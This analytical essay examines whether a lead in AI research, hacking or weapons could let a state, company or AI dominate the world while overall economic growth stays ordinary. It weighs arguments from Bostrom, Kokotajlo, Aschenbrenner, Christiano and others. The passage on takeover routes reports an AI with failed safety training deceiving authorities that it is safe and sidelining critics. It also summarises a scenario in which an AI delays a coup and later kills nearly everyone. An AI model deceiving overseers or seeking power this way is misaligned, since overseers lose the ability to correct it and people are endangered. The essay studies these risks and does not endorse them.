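# Decisive strategic advantage from a narrow AI lead without economy-wide growth

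## The question and the terms it needs

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over every rival so large that whoever holds it could dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a project that builds machines far more capable than people, and writers on AI policy have since applied it to states and companies. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of mental work. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) trace such proposals to the belief that whoever first controls AGI could take control of everyone else.

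Much writing on the subject measures how powerful AI has become by its effect on the economy. Daniel Kokotajlo collects examples in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). The forecaster Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster. The researcher Paul Christiano calls the arrival of powerful AI slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. An AI that left world growth at its usual 3 per cent or so a year would hardly register on these measures.

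Suppose that AI becomes superhuman at research, hacking and weapons design, while nursing, house-building and restaurants change little. People spend so much on those slow sectors that the economy as a whole still grows at about its usual rate. Would those sectors also limit what the leader in AI can do to its rivals?

Kokotajlo treats faster growth and loss of control as separate effects of better AI, which may follow after different lags. He calls the second effect the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Anyone who expects both at about the same time has to show that closely related capabilities produce them and that the lags are similar. Kokotajlo grants that growth could come first. His argument therefore shows that ordinary growth does not rule out danger from AI, but it does not show that domination is likely. The point of no return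 is also a looser condition than domination, because one of his routes to it is AI persuasion that wrecks public reasoning, which could happen without anyone becoming ruler.

### Decisive advantage and its weaker relatives

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other assets "sufficient to enable" the leading project "to achieve complete world domination". The definition covers only what the project could do, and he asks separately whether it would do it. The other assets could include money, territory and allies, so the definition leaves open whether technology alone could be enough. What counts as decisive also depends on the period. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

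Winning one war falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, imagines a United States whose AI would let it eventually defeat all of BRICS, the group that includes China, Russia and India, but with sizable losses. Such a country could win and still be unable to run the world, and the expected losses might keep it from fighting at all. Coercing a rival on one issue is a smaller achievement still. A government with better AI might extract a trade concession or a withdrawal from a disputed island, then have to bargain again over the next dispute.

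Domination is most easily confused with general military superiority. A superior force can expect to win most of the battles it chooses to fight, but it may be unable to govern the loser or to disarm an opponent that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States far outmatched its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and did not get the governments it wanted there. Mateusz also cites Iraq, a weaker example because American forces did remove the government they had set out to remove. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies. Mateusz equates this with Bostrom's concept, which may be too quick given the difference between winning battles and dominating an opponent.

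The power to destroy is also different from the power to rule. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, uses "major strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI that struck too early might kill hundreds of millions of people without gaining control over the survivors.

Writers who use Bostrom's phrase do not all mean the same threshold, and they differ mainly over how much loss and harm they allow. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose adherents expect the first builder of superintelligence to neutralise its opponents with few resources and little risk to itself. Mateusz means a state that can impose its values lastingly and without morally unacceptable harm. Bostrom's definition sets no limit on losses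 or harm, so a state that could conquer the world only through a ruinous nuclear war might meet it and fail the stricter ones. Bostrom considers such losses later, as a reason why a holder might not use its advantage.

Whether anyone reaches the threshold matters a lot because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe, if no one does, the losers of an AI race can still resist the winner, at least jointly, and may eventually catch up.

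### Gaining dominance and keeping it

Bostrom (2005) had earlier named the lasting form of dominance in *What is a Singleton?*. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy from inside or outside. Reaching that position and keeping it require different assets. A surprise attack might need an advantage that lasts a week, but staying on top for decades means watching laboratories, replacing worn-out equipment and keeping one's own side united.

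A technological lead and political dominance can also end at different times. A leader might use a short lead to shut down every rival AI project, after which it hardly matters how fast the rivals would have caught up. Or it might stay ahead for years without using its position, and then lose it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the premise that early advantages in AI can become a lasting geopolitical edge, which it calls the Durable Lead Assumption, because such advantages erode fast. This is a serious objection to a leader's plan to build up power gradually, but it has less force if the leader acts while the lead lasts.

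*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, distinguishes a first-mover advantage, which is an initial, time-limited lead, from a decisive economic advantage, in which better AI, wider use of it and reinvested gains reinforce one another until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance. Like Bostrom, Sytsma separates the capacity to dominate from any intention to do so. But his leader pulls ahead in productivity and income, so its rise would show up in economic statistics. This is nearly the opposite of the case in which AI brings dominance while the economy barely grows.

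Dominance might be easier to keep than to gain. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) concludes that claiming resources in space could let an already dominant country lock in its position but could not make a country dominant, unless the contest for those resources is winner-takes-all. Conquests that the conqueror cannot hold are more familiar. Someone who believes a cyberattack could paralyse a great power and someone who believes nobody can rule for long without factories may both be right, even if they appear to disagree, because the first belief is about gaining dominance and the second is about keeping it.

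### GDP and the Baumol effect

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a given period. Only final goods count, so statisticians include a loaf of bread but don't add the baker's flour separately, because the price of the loaf already covers it. They adjust growth figures for changes in prices, so higher prices alone do not count as growth.

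GDP leaves out unpaid work at home, the resale of old houses and shares, and much of the benefit people get from free services. It measures production over a period, not the stock of warships, power stations or computer chips that a country already owns. It also doesn't measure what a product could do to an enemy. Statisticians generally value government services that aren't sold, such as defence, at what they cost to provide. A government's cyber weapon that could black out a continent therefore adds roughly the cost of the salaries, equipment and computing that went into it. Statisticians value software that a company writes for its own use in much the same way. If a developer uses an AI but has not released or sold it, the AI's contribution to GDP can therefore reflect its cost and be a very poor guide to its abilities.

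The Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, explains how one sector can improve quickly without speeding up growth across the economy. For example, a worker in a television factory makes far more sets than a worker did sixty years ago, while a barber still needs about as long for each haircut. As factory pay rises, barbers' pay has to rise too, or they would leave the trade. Since barbers are paid more for the same number of haircuts, haircuts become more expensive relative to televisions. People still get their hair cut, so haircuts take a growing share of their spending.

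Economy-wide growth is roughly an average of growth in each sector, weighted by the sector's share of spending. As haircuts take up a larger share, their slow growth pulls the average down. The factory's success has reduced its own share, so its growth counts for less. This effect depends on customers continuing to buy haircuts as the price rises, and would fade if they started cutting their own hair.

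AI could produce the same pattern on a larger scale, with code and research in place of televisions. Some sectors may stay slow because of law rather than because the work is hard to speed up. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a forum post, suggests that governments might keep AI out of housing and medicine, and that there could then be very strong AI tools "even if they're not making everybody rich". The Baumol effect describes how sectors combine into total growth and doesn't limit how good the fast sector becomes. Whether the slow sectors also hold back an army depends on how much of the economy that army needs.

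### Narrow leads and broad bases

A narrow lead is superiority in a few strategic fields, such as AI research, cyber operations or one class of weapon, without superiority in the economy as a whole. A broad economic base is the industry, labour, energy, finance and skills from which a state draws military power. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) similarly considers the projection of force separately from the resources that support national power.

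Bostrom lists six tasks at which a machine might vastly outdo people: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economically productive work. Only the last is economic in the ordinary sense. He thinks a specialised engineering AI could conceivably excel at technology research while lacking the other skills, but he is unsure whether any machine would stay that specialised for long. If none would, narrow leads may be brief, because the same AI would soon be good at running factories too.

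People disagree about how much a team with a narrow lead would have to outweigh. In an online reading group on Bostrom's book, which Grace (2014) hosted in *Superintelligence 7*, one participant disputed the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He argued that the team would have to match only a well-chosen part of the world economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold rise, which would put the team on a par with a trillion-dollar budget, would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Both were comparing resources. A stronger version of the first argument would be that the team needs to defeat only the few systems those armies depend on, such as their communications, and comparing budgets cannot settle whether it could do so.

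Ordinary growth and a narrow lead are also separate conditions, though people often confuse them. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so an American lead in AI would have a broad economic base even if AI added nothing to American growth. A start-up with identical AI would have a narrow lead because it would lack that base.

### Who might hold the lead

The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could be a state, a company, a small group of people or an AI system. Bostrom warns against confusing the people who build a technology with those who control it. For example, scientists and engineers made the atomic bomb, but the US military controlled them, and the government directed the military.

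A state already has an army, a tax base and perhaps nuclear weapons, and its main worry is other states. A company may have better AI than any ministry, but its government can tax it, break it up or nationalise it. Forethought still calls it "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, though less likely than for a country. A small group that seizes the government from within gains its arsenal and economy without having to defeat the state from outside. Its members then have to fear one another, since a faction that has pushed out its colleagues can split again.

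An AI system that acted as a single agent would not have that last problem, and Bostrom adds that it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe. But it would start as software, with no territory or body, and would depend on machines it could hijack or people it could persuade. An argument that a company is too weak to fight a state therefore has little bearing on an AI that has persuaded a state to fight for it.

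### Three positions

Some argue that a narrow lead is enough, because superiority in AI research, cyber operations or weapons could let its holder disable or subdue every rival before the wider economy has changed much. Others reply that lasting power needs a broad economy, because a leader still has to build, fuel and replace the equipment it uses to fight and govern. They add that the sectors that slow its growth will also slow its conquests. A third group expects rivals to catch up or intervene, through imitation, espionage, sabotage or war, before any lead becomes decisive, however large the leader's economy is.

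## The case that a narrow lead is enough

The belief that a narrow lead is enough rests mainly on an argument about timing. Kokotajlo supplies most of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, adds the claim that a short lead could be decisive. Neither sets out the whole case, but their claims fit together roughly like this:

1. Advances in AI cause both faster economic growth and shifts of power, so power does not have to wait for growth.
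2. The two effects need partly different capabilities. Speeding up the world economy takes AI that can do a large share of human work, whereas seizing power might take only a few skills, such as hacking, strategy and weapons research.
3. They also follow after different delays. Growth waits for products, factories and customers, while a war or a political struggle can be over sooner.
4. The capabilities that bring power may therefore arrive and take effect while growth is still ordinary.
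5. Whoever has them first can turn them on AI research and weapons design, so that a lead of months grows into a gap that rival militaries cannot close.
6. A leader could therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage before measured output changes much.

The conclusion is only about gaining dominance, not about keeping it.

### Different capabilities and different delays

Kokotajlo argues that economic growth would be a poor warning sign of an AI takeover, whether the strategically important skills arrive together or separately. If they arrive together because they depend on the same underlying abilities, AI would pass quickly from doing everything badly and expensively to doing everything well and cheaply, and a takeover could come before the economy had time to respond. If they arrive separately, the skills that speed up the economy could come before or after those that bring power.

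If the relevant AI capabilities arrive separately, they could arrive in any order. Even if they arrive together, domination without economy-wide growth is likely only if AI goes from bad and expensive to good and cheap within months. If that change took several years, it would show up in the growth figures.

Kokotajlo argues that accelerating the world economy would often take longer than a military campaign. Companies would have to design new products and robots, test them, build factories and chip plants, and displace established firms that paid off their fixed costs long ago. Cortés, by comparison, conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo grants that many wars take longer, and his case relies more on the spread of possible delays than on any average.

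Two estimates suggest that the economy could respond slowly to AI. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers the gap between the first AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and the time when AI does half of them. He puts a 25 per cent chance on a gap of less than three years and a 50 per cent chance on less than ten. The economists Jones and Tonetti modelled automation in which the tasks that people still do limit total output. In their model, output in 2040 is only 4 per cent higher than it would have been without the acceleration from automation. The first estimate is a blogger's judgement and the second comes from a model fitted to past data, but both make a long delay before rapid growth plausible. Neither estimate covers how long it would take to turn AI into military or political power. If that also takes ten years, a decisive advantage might not come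 before economy-wide growth.

### How power could shift first

Kokotajlo lists nine kinds of scenario, the last of which is "unknown unknowns". One group concerns the price of running AI. New capabilities tend to appear first in AIs that are very expensive to run, and an AI has to be cheaper than the people it replaces before it can transform ordinary work. But a political faction might gladly pay a million dollars a day for a single AI adviser that could bring it to power. In a more detailed version, a government requisitions the country's main computing centres and builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI is clumsy with physical objects but very good at science and at predicting people, and it outwits its opponents even though it is far too expensive for most jobs.

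Price seems more likely to keep such a system out of the economy for about two years than for a decade. Luke Emberson and David Roodman, whose report appears on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, found in September 2026 that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, an hour of work that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 after one year and $60 after two, which is within the range of professional pay. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so the rate might not carry over to an AI statesman. Two years could be enough for a coup or a short war if the AI was ready to act on the first day.

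An AI with goals of its own might not need to defeat anyone by force. Kokotajlo suggests that it would only have to neutralise its opposition, which he described in 2020 as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who write about the danger. If the AI's safety training had failed, it could assure the authorities that the training had worked and that the critics were paranoid. Many respected people would probably be saying so already. People could do much the same with AI that has no goals of its own. For example, a company that dismissed the risks could use its latest models to win the argument. This route to power takes little effort and suits an AI that can wait, but it is of little use to a state, because silencing critics at home does not weaken a foreign army.

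Growth could also stay ordinary because the leaders refuse to sell their AI. In a cold war between superpowers, most of the best AI research might go into systems that their developers use but don't release or sell. Kokotajlo gives this possibility only two sentences and doesn't mention that a country that hoards its AI gives up income that could pay for more chips and researchers. A rival that sells its AI can reinvest that income. Hoarding therefore suits a leader that is already well ahead or expects the contest to end soon.

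The last route does not depend on secrecy. Suppose that AI tools speed up research, including the research that produces the next tools. A tool good enough to lift world growth above 3 per cent might take two years to spread through the economy. Its successors could arrive in that time, and one of them might be dangerous almost at once. Kokotajlo compares this to a sonic boom, which reaches a listener only after the aircraft has passed.

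Paul Christiano disputes this. In a later review on the forum page of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo reports a conversation in which Christiano argued that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Companies could then deploy each generation to speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but did not change his view.

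Kokotajlo argues that having several routes makes it more likely that at least one of them comes before growth. That is true, but the routes are not independent, because costly AI, hoarding and fast research tools all require a wide gap between the best AI in existence and the AI in general use. If Christiano is right about deployment, all three become less likely.

As a precedent, Kokotajlo cites the European conquest of much of the world by 1700, well before world growth took off around 1850. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* replied that growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population had grown by 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39 per cent a year between 1500 and 1700. The commenter likened this to modern American output doubling in 15 years and then again in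 seven. Kokotajlo noted that these figures measured population, not output, but he conceded that the case gave less support than he had thought to the idea that control could be lost before growth accelerates.

### The point of no return

Most of these scenarios lead to the point of no return, after which people can do little to reduce the risks from AI. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* (2020) gives three examples, and no one yet rules the world in any of them.

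In one scenario, a superhuman AI is still confined to its laboratory, but nobody knows how to make it safe and other developers will soon release their own. Conquest might still be years away. In another, weaker AIs have spread through the economy, and so much money depends on them that politicians will not slow them down. In a third, AI persuasion ruins public debate while AI is good at little else.

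A decisive strategic advantage can also exist without a point of no return. A cautious government with that advantage might use it to shut down dangerous projects everywhere, which could reduce the risk. The date of the point of no return also depends on whose abilities one counts, since a small research community could lose its influence long before governments lose theirs. And in the example of AIs spread through the economy, growth is already starting to pick up. Evidence that the point of no return could come early is therefore only weak evidence that anyone could dominate the world early.

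*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes how people could lose control of AI years before it kills them. A fictional American company keeps its best models to itself for most of 2027 and uses them to build better ones. People probably have their last chance to keep control in December 2027. The newest AI could plausibly attempt a coup then, but it holds back because people could still switch it off and because they have nuclear weapons. It kills nearly everyone in 2030, after robot factories have spread over much of the planet. So in Kokotajlo's own story, the AI waits for something like a broad economic base before it strikes. The economy is also already growing fast when people lose control, with GDP "ballooning" in December 2027.

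### A lead of months

Kokotajlo's argument leaves open how large a lead would have to be. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human experts, could matter as much as the American-led coalition's technology did against Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. In his view, a country that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it with other strengths, but superintelligence would speed up every field of military research at once, and he imagines a century of progress in less than ten years. He thinks the lead would probably be enough even to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent.

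His claim about months depends on AI improving itself very rapidly, so that a few months could separate AI that is about as good as people from AI that is far better. He writes that merely having the first superintelligences would perhaps be enough, "even before being broadly deployed". He mentions hacking that shuts down an opponent's armed forces, modest drone swarms that threaten to kill its leaders, and engineered pathogens. The drones and pathogens have to be manufactured, so if the side with the lead has had no time to build anything, it would have to rely mainly on hacking. Aschenbrenner also hedges this claim more than the rest. He says that militaries without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within "a matter of years".

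He supports only part of the view that a narrow lead is enough, because he also expects the economy to grow very fast. He thinks that once robots can do physical work, growth could reach tens of per cent a year, and the leaders' output would far exceed everyone else's within a decade. In his account, the leader ends up with billions of drones, which are also better than its rivals' drones. The narrow lead matters early on, before the factories are running.

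Kokotajlo does not expect a permanently sluggish economy either. His group, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario *AI 2040* in 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence by ten years, and world output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70 per cent a year. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast, but it makes clear that his 2020 claim was about whether domination or growth comes first. Both men expect any period of domination without growth to be short, and neither gives arguments that AI could bring domination while the economy stays ordinary for decades.

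### Strategic research or broad automation

Governments and companies might use their best AI on research before anything else. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of the economic gain will instead come from AI doing ordinary jobs. Research and development has accounted for only about 20 per cent of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. It also involves laboratory work and long-term planning, which are hard to automate. They expect that by the time AI can do most research, it will already be doing many other jobs, and growth will have picked up.

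Those who think a narrow lead is enough can accept the point about economic value, because GDP is a poor guide to military power. Automating accounting might raise a country's output a good deal without making its military any stronger. Automating AI research, chip design, cyber operations and weapons development could therefore raise national power more than automating a much larger number of ordinary jobs. Rivalry between states would also push governments to put military uses ahead of consumer ones.

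Several reasons suggest that AI research will be automated early. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so even an expensive AI could be worth using in their place. Research progress depends on the best ideas, so an AI could be useful even if many of its ideas were bad, whereas a surgeon can't make up for a fatal mistake with a later success. Few laws require a person to do AI research, and AI companies understand it better than any other work they might automate.

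None of this fully answers Erdil and Barnett's argument about timing. If AI takes over many ordinary jobs before it can do most research, the economy will have changed by the time strategic research produces results, however much power that research brings. The high salaries suggest the opposite order, but they are for AI research and are little evidence about weapons research, where much of the work involves building and testing physical things.

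### Useful tasks and dangerous ones

AI will probably learn to do something profitable before it learns to do something catastrophic, because there are far more ways for it to be useful than ways for it to cause a point of no return. Kokotajlo argues that this doesn't mean growth would accelerate first, since a few profitable uses would not be enough. Businesses already automate some tasks every year, and the economy still grows at its usual rate. For growth to speed up, AI would have to automate an unusually large share of what people do, perhaps 30 per cent. By then, he thinks, it could well have automated the tasks needed for at least one route to a point of no return.

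The 30 per cent is an illustration, not an estimate, and the reply depends heavily on which tasks it covers. Suppose that a takeover needs ten tasks and that AI has automated a random 30 per cent of all tasks. The chance that it has automated all ten is 0.3 to the power of ten, or about six in a million. With three tasks, the chance is still under 3 per cent. So the reply fails if the tasks that bring power are a random sample of human work, but it is much stronger if they are mostly tasks that AI learns early, such as programming, research and persuasion.

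A leading state also doesn't have to automate everything, because it already has soldiers, spies and engineers and could use AI only where AI is far better than its rivals' people. An AI acting alone would have to recruit or deceive people to do the rest, so the reply is more convincing for a state than for an AI.

Kokotajlo also answers a milder objection, that the lack of major economic applications was at least some evidence against powerful AI arriving soon. He agrees that the market value of the leading AI companies would be a significantly better guide than GDP. Investors can bid up a company's shares years before its products change the economy. But share prices depend on expected profits, so they could fail to reflect a secret government project that was never intended to sell anything.

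### Which premises need evidence

The claim that growth and power are separate effects of AI is hard to dispute, and the evidence that the economy would respond slowly is reasonable. The premise that most needs support is that a few superhuman skills can be converted into control over rivals within months. Conversion means turning a capability into usable military or political power, including slow steps such as building weapons and persuading commanders to rely on them. Kokotajlo supports this premise with historical conquests, and Aschenbrenner supports it with a war that the United States fought using weapons it had spent decades developing and building. Neither the conquests nor the war shows a state turning a new research advantage into domination within months.

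The case also needs evidence that AI can keep improving quickly, because a lead of a few months gives little advantage if progress slows. It needs evidence, too, that rivals will stay behind, unable to steal or copy the leader's methods, until the leader is ready to act. Even a leader with all of these advantages would have to know that it had them. A government unsure whether its AI could disable an enemy's forces might hesitate to risk a war, and it could lose its lead by waiting a few months.

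## The case that lasting power needs a broad economy

Suppose a country's AI could paralyse a rival's armed forces for a month. Before the month was over, the country would need soldiers to occupy the ports, ships to carry them, fuel, spare parts, police, and the money to keep paying for it all for years. People who think lasting power needs a broad economic base argue that who rules depends on these resources, and that a lead in AI research or hacking supplies few of them. Historians and scholars of international relations have made this argument about armies and empires. Some AI forecasters add that a leader could not get far ahead even in research while the rest of its economy stood still.

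### Wealth and armies

The historian Paul Kennedy gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which covers five centuries. Kennedy argued that states whose economies grow faster can eventually afford larger fleets and armies, and that the side with more productive resources has usually won long wars between coalitions. A great power that takes on more commitments than its economy can support, as Kennedy thought Habsburg Spain did, spends on defence what it could have invested and falls further behind. These effects play out over decades, and military strength often lags behind economic strength, so the richest state at a given moment need not have the strongest army. Kennedy's argument therefore allows that a state with a smaller economy could win quickly, but suggests that it would struggle to hold what it had won.

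In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the political scientist John Mearsheimer uses the term latent power for the raw material of military strength, mainly wealth and population. He doesn't measure it by GDP alone. For the years from 1816 to 1960, he gives equal weight to a state's iron and steel production and its energy consumption. By that measure, stagnation in restaurants and nursing homes would reduce a country's latent power much less than a shortage of steel and electricity. The argument that lasting power needs a broad economy is therefore strongest for industry and energy, and slow growth in total output does not by itself show that a state is weak.

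Mearsheimer also thinks it virtually impossible for any state to dominate the whole world, largely because armies struggle to cross oceans to conquer other great powers. His one exception is a state with such clear nuclear superiority that it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. That superiority would be a narrow lead, and if AI could provide it, Mearsheimer's theory would not rule out world domination.

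Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely. Many other accounts favour the country that invents a technology and dominates the new industry. General-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and the computer, keep improving, have uses in most industries, and bring their full benefits only after people have changed many other things to suit them. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to American firms adopting machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, with plenty of ordinary mechanical engineers to help them. In the 1980s many people expected Japan, which was ahead in memory chips and consumer electronics,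 to overtake the United States. It did not, and in the early 2000s Americans still had nearly twice as many computers per head as the Japanese.

On this view, a country with the world's best AI laboratory but few engineers who can fit AI into shipyards and supply depots would get little of the benefit. However, Ding is explaining which economy leads after several decades, and a government that hoped to disarm its rivals within months would not wait for AI to improve its shipyards.

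### How militaries took up electricity

Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of power* (2023) applies the same idea to armed forces, tracing how slowly militaries adopted electricity between the mid-1800s and the First World War. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, and by 1914 the Royal Navy had a patchy worldwide network. Aircraft took longer. Some carried radios at the end of the First World War, but the radios worked very badly, and Germany did not fully equip its air force with them until 1938, fifty years after Hertz's demonstration. Institutional resistance also caused delay. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to adopt it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship.

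Armed forces also depended on civilian industry for people and equipment. Shortly before the First World War, the US Army struggled to keep its electricians because private companies paid around $100 a month, while the Army paid sergeants with the same skills about $40. The Army had wired its coastal forts for direct current, but it switched to the alternating current that civilian power companies used because a separate system became expensive to maintain. Electric motors also helped armies indirectly by making it easier for factories to mass-produce weapons.

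Russia's experience shows how a weak civilian industry could undermine military power. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, German forces captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers. One of the two main Russian armies there had only 25 telephones and a few Morse machines, and the Germans could follow Russian marching orders because the Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt them. The Russian military had tried hard to modernise by paying for research, training scientists and subsidising companies. In 1904 it had jammed Japanese naval radio, the first use of electronic warfare in combat. But Russia imported its high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, and its own factories could not replace them when the war cut off supplies.

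Ding and Dafoe test whether Russia was so poor and badly organised that it would have struggled with any new technology. They compare electricity with submarines, which appeared in the same period but had few civilian uses. Russia did much better with submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric boats before the war and built the world's first submarine minelayer. In the Baltic, one class of Russian submarine sank eight merchant ships in 1916 and 1917, compared with 15 that British submarines sank there during the war. A navy could run submarines with a fairly small group of specialists, whereas electrifying a whole military required skilled people throughout it.

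The comparison supports their account of electricity, but it also supports the opposing view. A country with a weak industrial economy fielded good submarines within about a decade of the first modern ones, so a state can be strong in one class of weapon without a broad industrial base. The question for AI is whether its military value will come from a few such weapons or from many small improvements in logistics, communications and intelligence. Ding and Dafoe expect the small improvements to matter more. They suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effect might not come until around the 2050s.

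That date is the weakest part of their argument. It comes from a single case, and they cite evidence that economies now respond to new general-purpose technologies faster than they used to. Armies already have computers that can run AI or connect to it, and unlike electricity, AI can do some of the work of adapting itself to new uses. Their point about civilian skills is stronger, because an army that wants AI in every supply depot will still compete with private companies for the people who can install it.

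### Output as a barometer

Paul Christiano reaches a similar view by considering how AI will improve. He thinks growth in world output is a good indicator of the other effects of powerful AI, including large military advantages. He argues that before anyone has AI that could double world output in a year, someone will have weaker AI that could raise it by about 50 per cent in a year. He expects the gap between the two to last years, not months. By the time AI could overwhelm an army, the leader's rivals would have lived through several years of obvious upheaval and would have fairly strong AI of their own.

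The barometer works only if companies widely use the weaker AI, which laws, high running costs or secrecy could prevent. Christiano thinks, however, that secrecy would usually make a project lose its lead.

### Selling AI or hoarding it

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a leading project could pull ahead by keeping its discoveries secret. It would have its own discoveries as well as everything others published, so it could know more than any single rival even if the rest of the world made far more discoveries.

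Christiano replied that this leaves out trade. Companies pay to use one another's private technology all the time, and the sellers spend the money on developing more. A project that sells nothing has less to spend on chips, energy and other companies' inventions. When AI products were worth little, projects could rely on investors and lose little by not selling. As the products become more valuable, projects that keep them secret give up more revenue.

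Suppose two AI companies each spend $10 billion a year. One sells its models and doubles its budget every year, while the other keeps its models secret and gets a steady $10 billion a year from investors. After three years the seller is spending $80 billion a year, eight times as much as the other company. Selling need not give much away, since a company can charge for a model's answers without releasing the model. Kokotajlo accepted much of this. He agreed that if AI were making the economy grow very fast, the investors who could fund the leading project one year might be very poor compared with the investors of a few years later.

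But Kokotajlo pointed out that a government could fund a secret project without selling anything, by taxing the whole economy, including the companies that sell AI. The project's budget would then grow along with the economy. Christiano granted that a major power could pull ahead of the others technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He still doubted that a project that began as a tiny part of the world economy could do the same. Kokotajlo doubted that a company could take over the world just by selling good products, because governments would tax it, nationalise it or copy it.

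Kokotajlo's answer depends on the secret project having a broad economy to draw on, so it works well for the United States or China but doesn't help a start-up. Christiano's argument loses some of its force when growth is ordinary, because investors who stay out of the AI boom do not fall far behind the overall economy. They could still fall behind the companies that sell AI. Sales of $100 billion a year would be about 0.1 per cent of world output, so AI companies could become rich enough to outbid a secretive rival for chips long before growth figures showed anything unusual.

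### Research and the rest of the economy

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before most research, partly because they estimate that research explains only a fifth of American productivity growth. Output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Roughly half of that came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. About 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 points of this to privately funded research. Erdil and Barnett add about as much again for public research, bringing the total to 0.4 of the 1.9 points. Better management, practice on the job and the spread of existing knowledge account for much of the rest.

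There is much more ordinary labour than research labour for AI to automate. Americans spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett estimate that a 1 per cent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent, roughly five times the effect of a 1 per cent increase in research. Even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, which they think unlikely, labour would still have twice the effect.

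Erdil and Barnett's other reason is that research takes a wide range of abilities. Of the 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists, they judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks, which also included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI that could do all 14 would have to operate equipment, run long projects and work with other people, and with those abilities it could replace a large share of the workforce. They therefore expect several waves of job losses before AI speeds up science dramatically, which would give the public and foreign governments plenty of warning.

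Medical science is a fair guide to research on pathogens or new materials, but it makes the case look too strong for hacking and much AI research, which happen almost entirely on computers. Erdil and Barnett also count planning a study among the tasks that need more than abstract reasoning, although planning requires no physical work. They separately doubt that AI research would take off by itself, because improving software may also require more chips for experiments. If they are wrong about that, research's small share of past growth would be weak evidence of how fast a leader could improve its AI.

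They concede that AI that fully automated research, and did nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. This complicates the view that a leader could achieve domination during ordinary growth, because a leader with such an AI could keep growth ordinary only by keeping most of the results out of its civilian economy, or by acting before those results reached it.

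### Outgrowing everyone else

If power comes from the economy, a country might dominate the world by growing faster than everyone else. Tom Davidson of Forethought explains how AI could make this possible. Countries that grow at the same steady percentage rate keep the same relative size forever. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more workers, who produce more output, so its growth rate rises as its economy gets larger. In his simplest model, the growth rate is proportional to output. Output after t years is then

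Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the speed.

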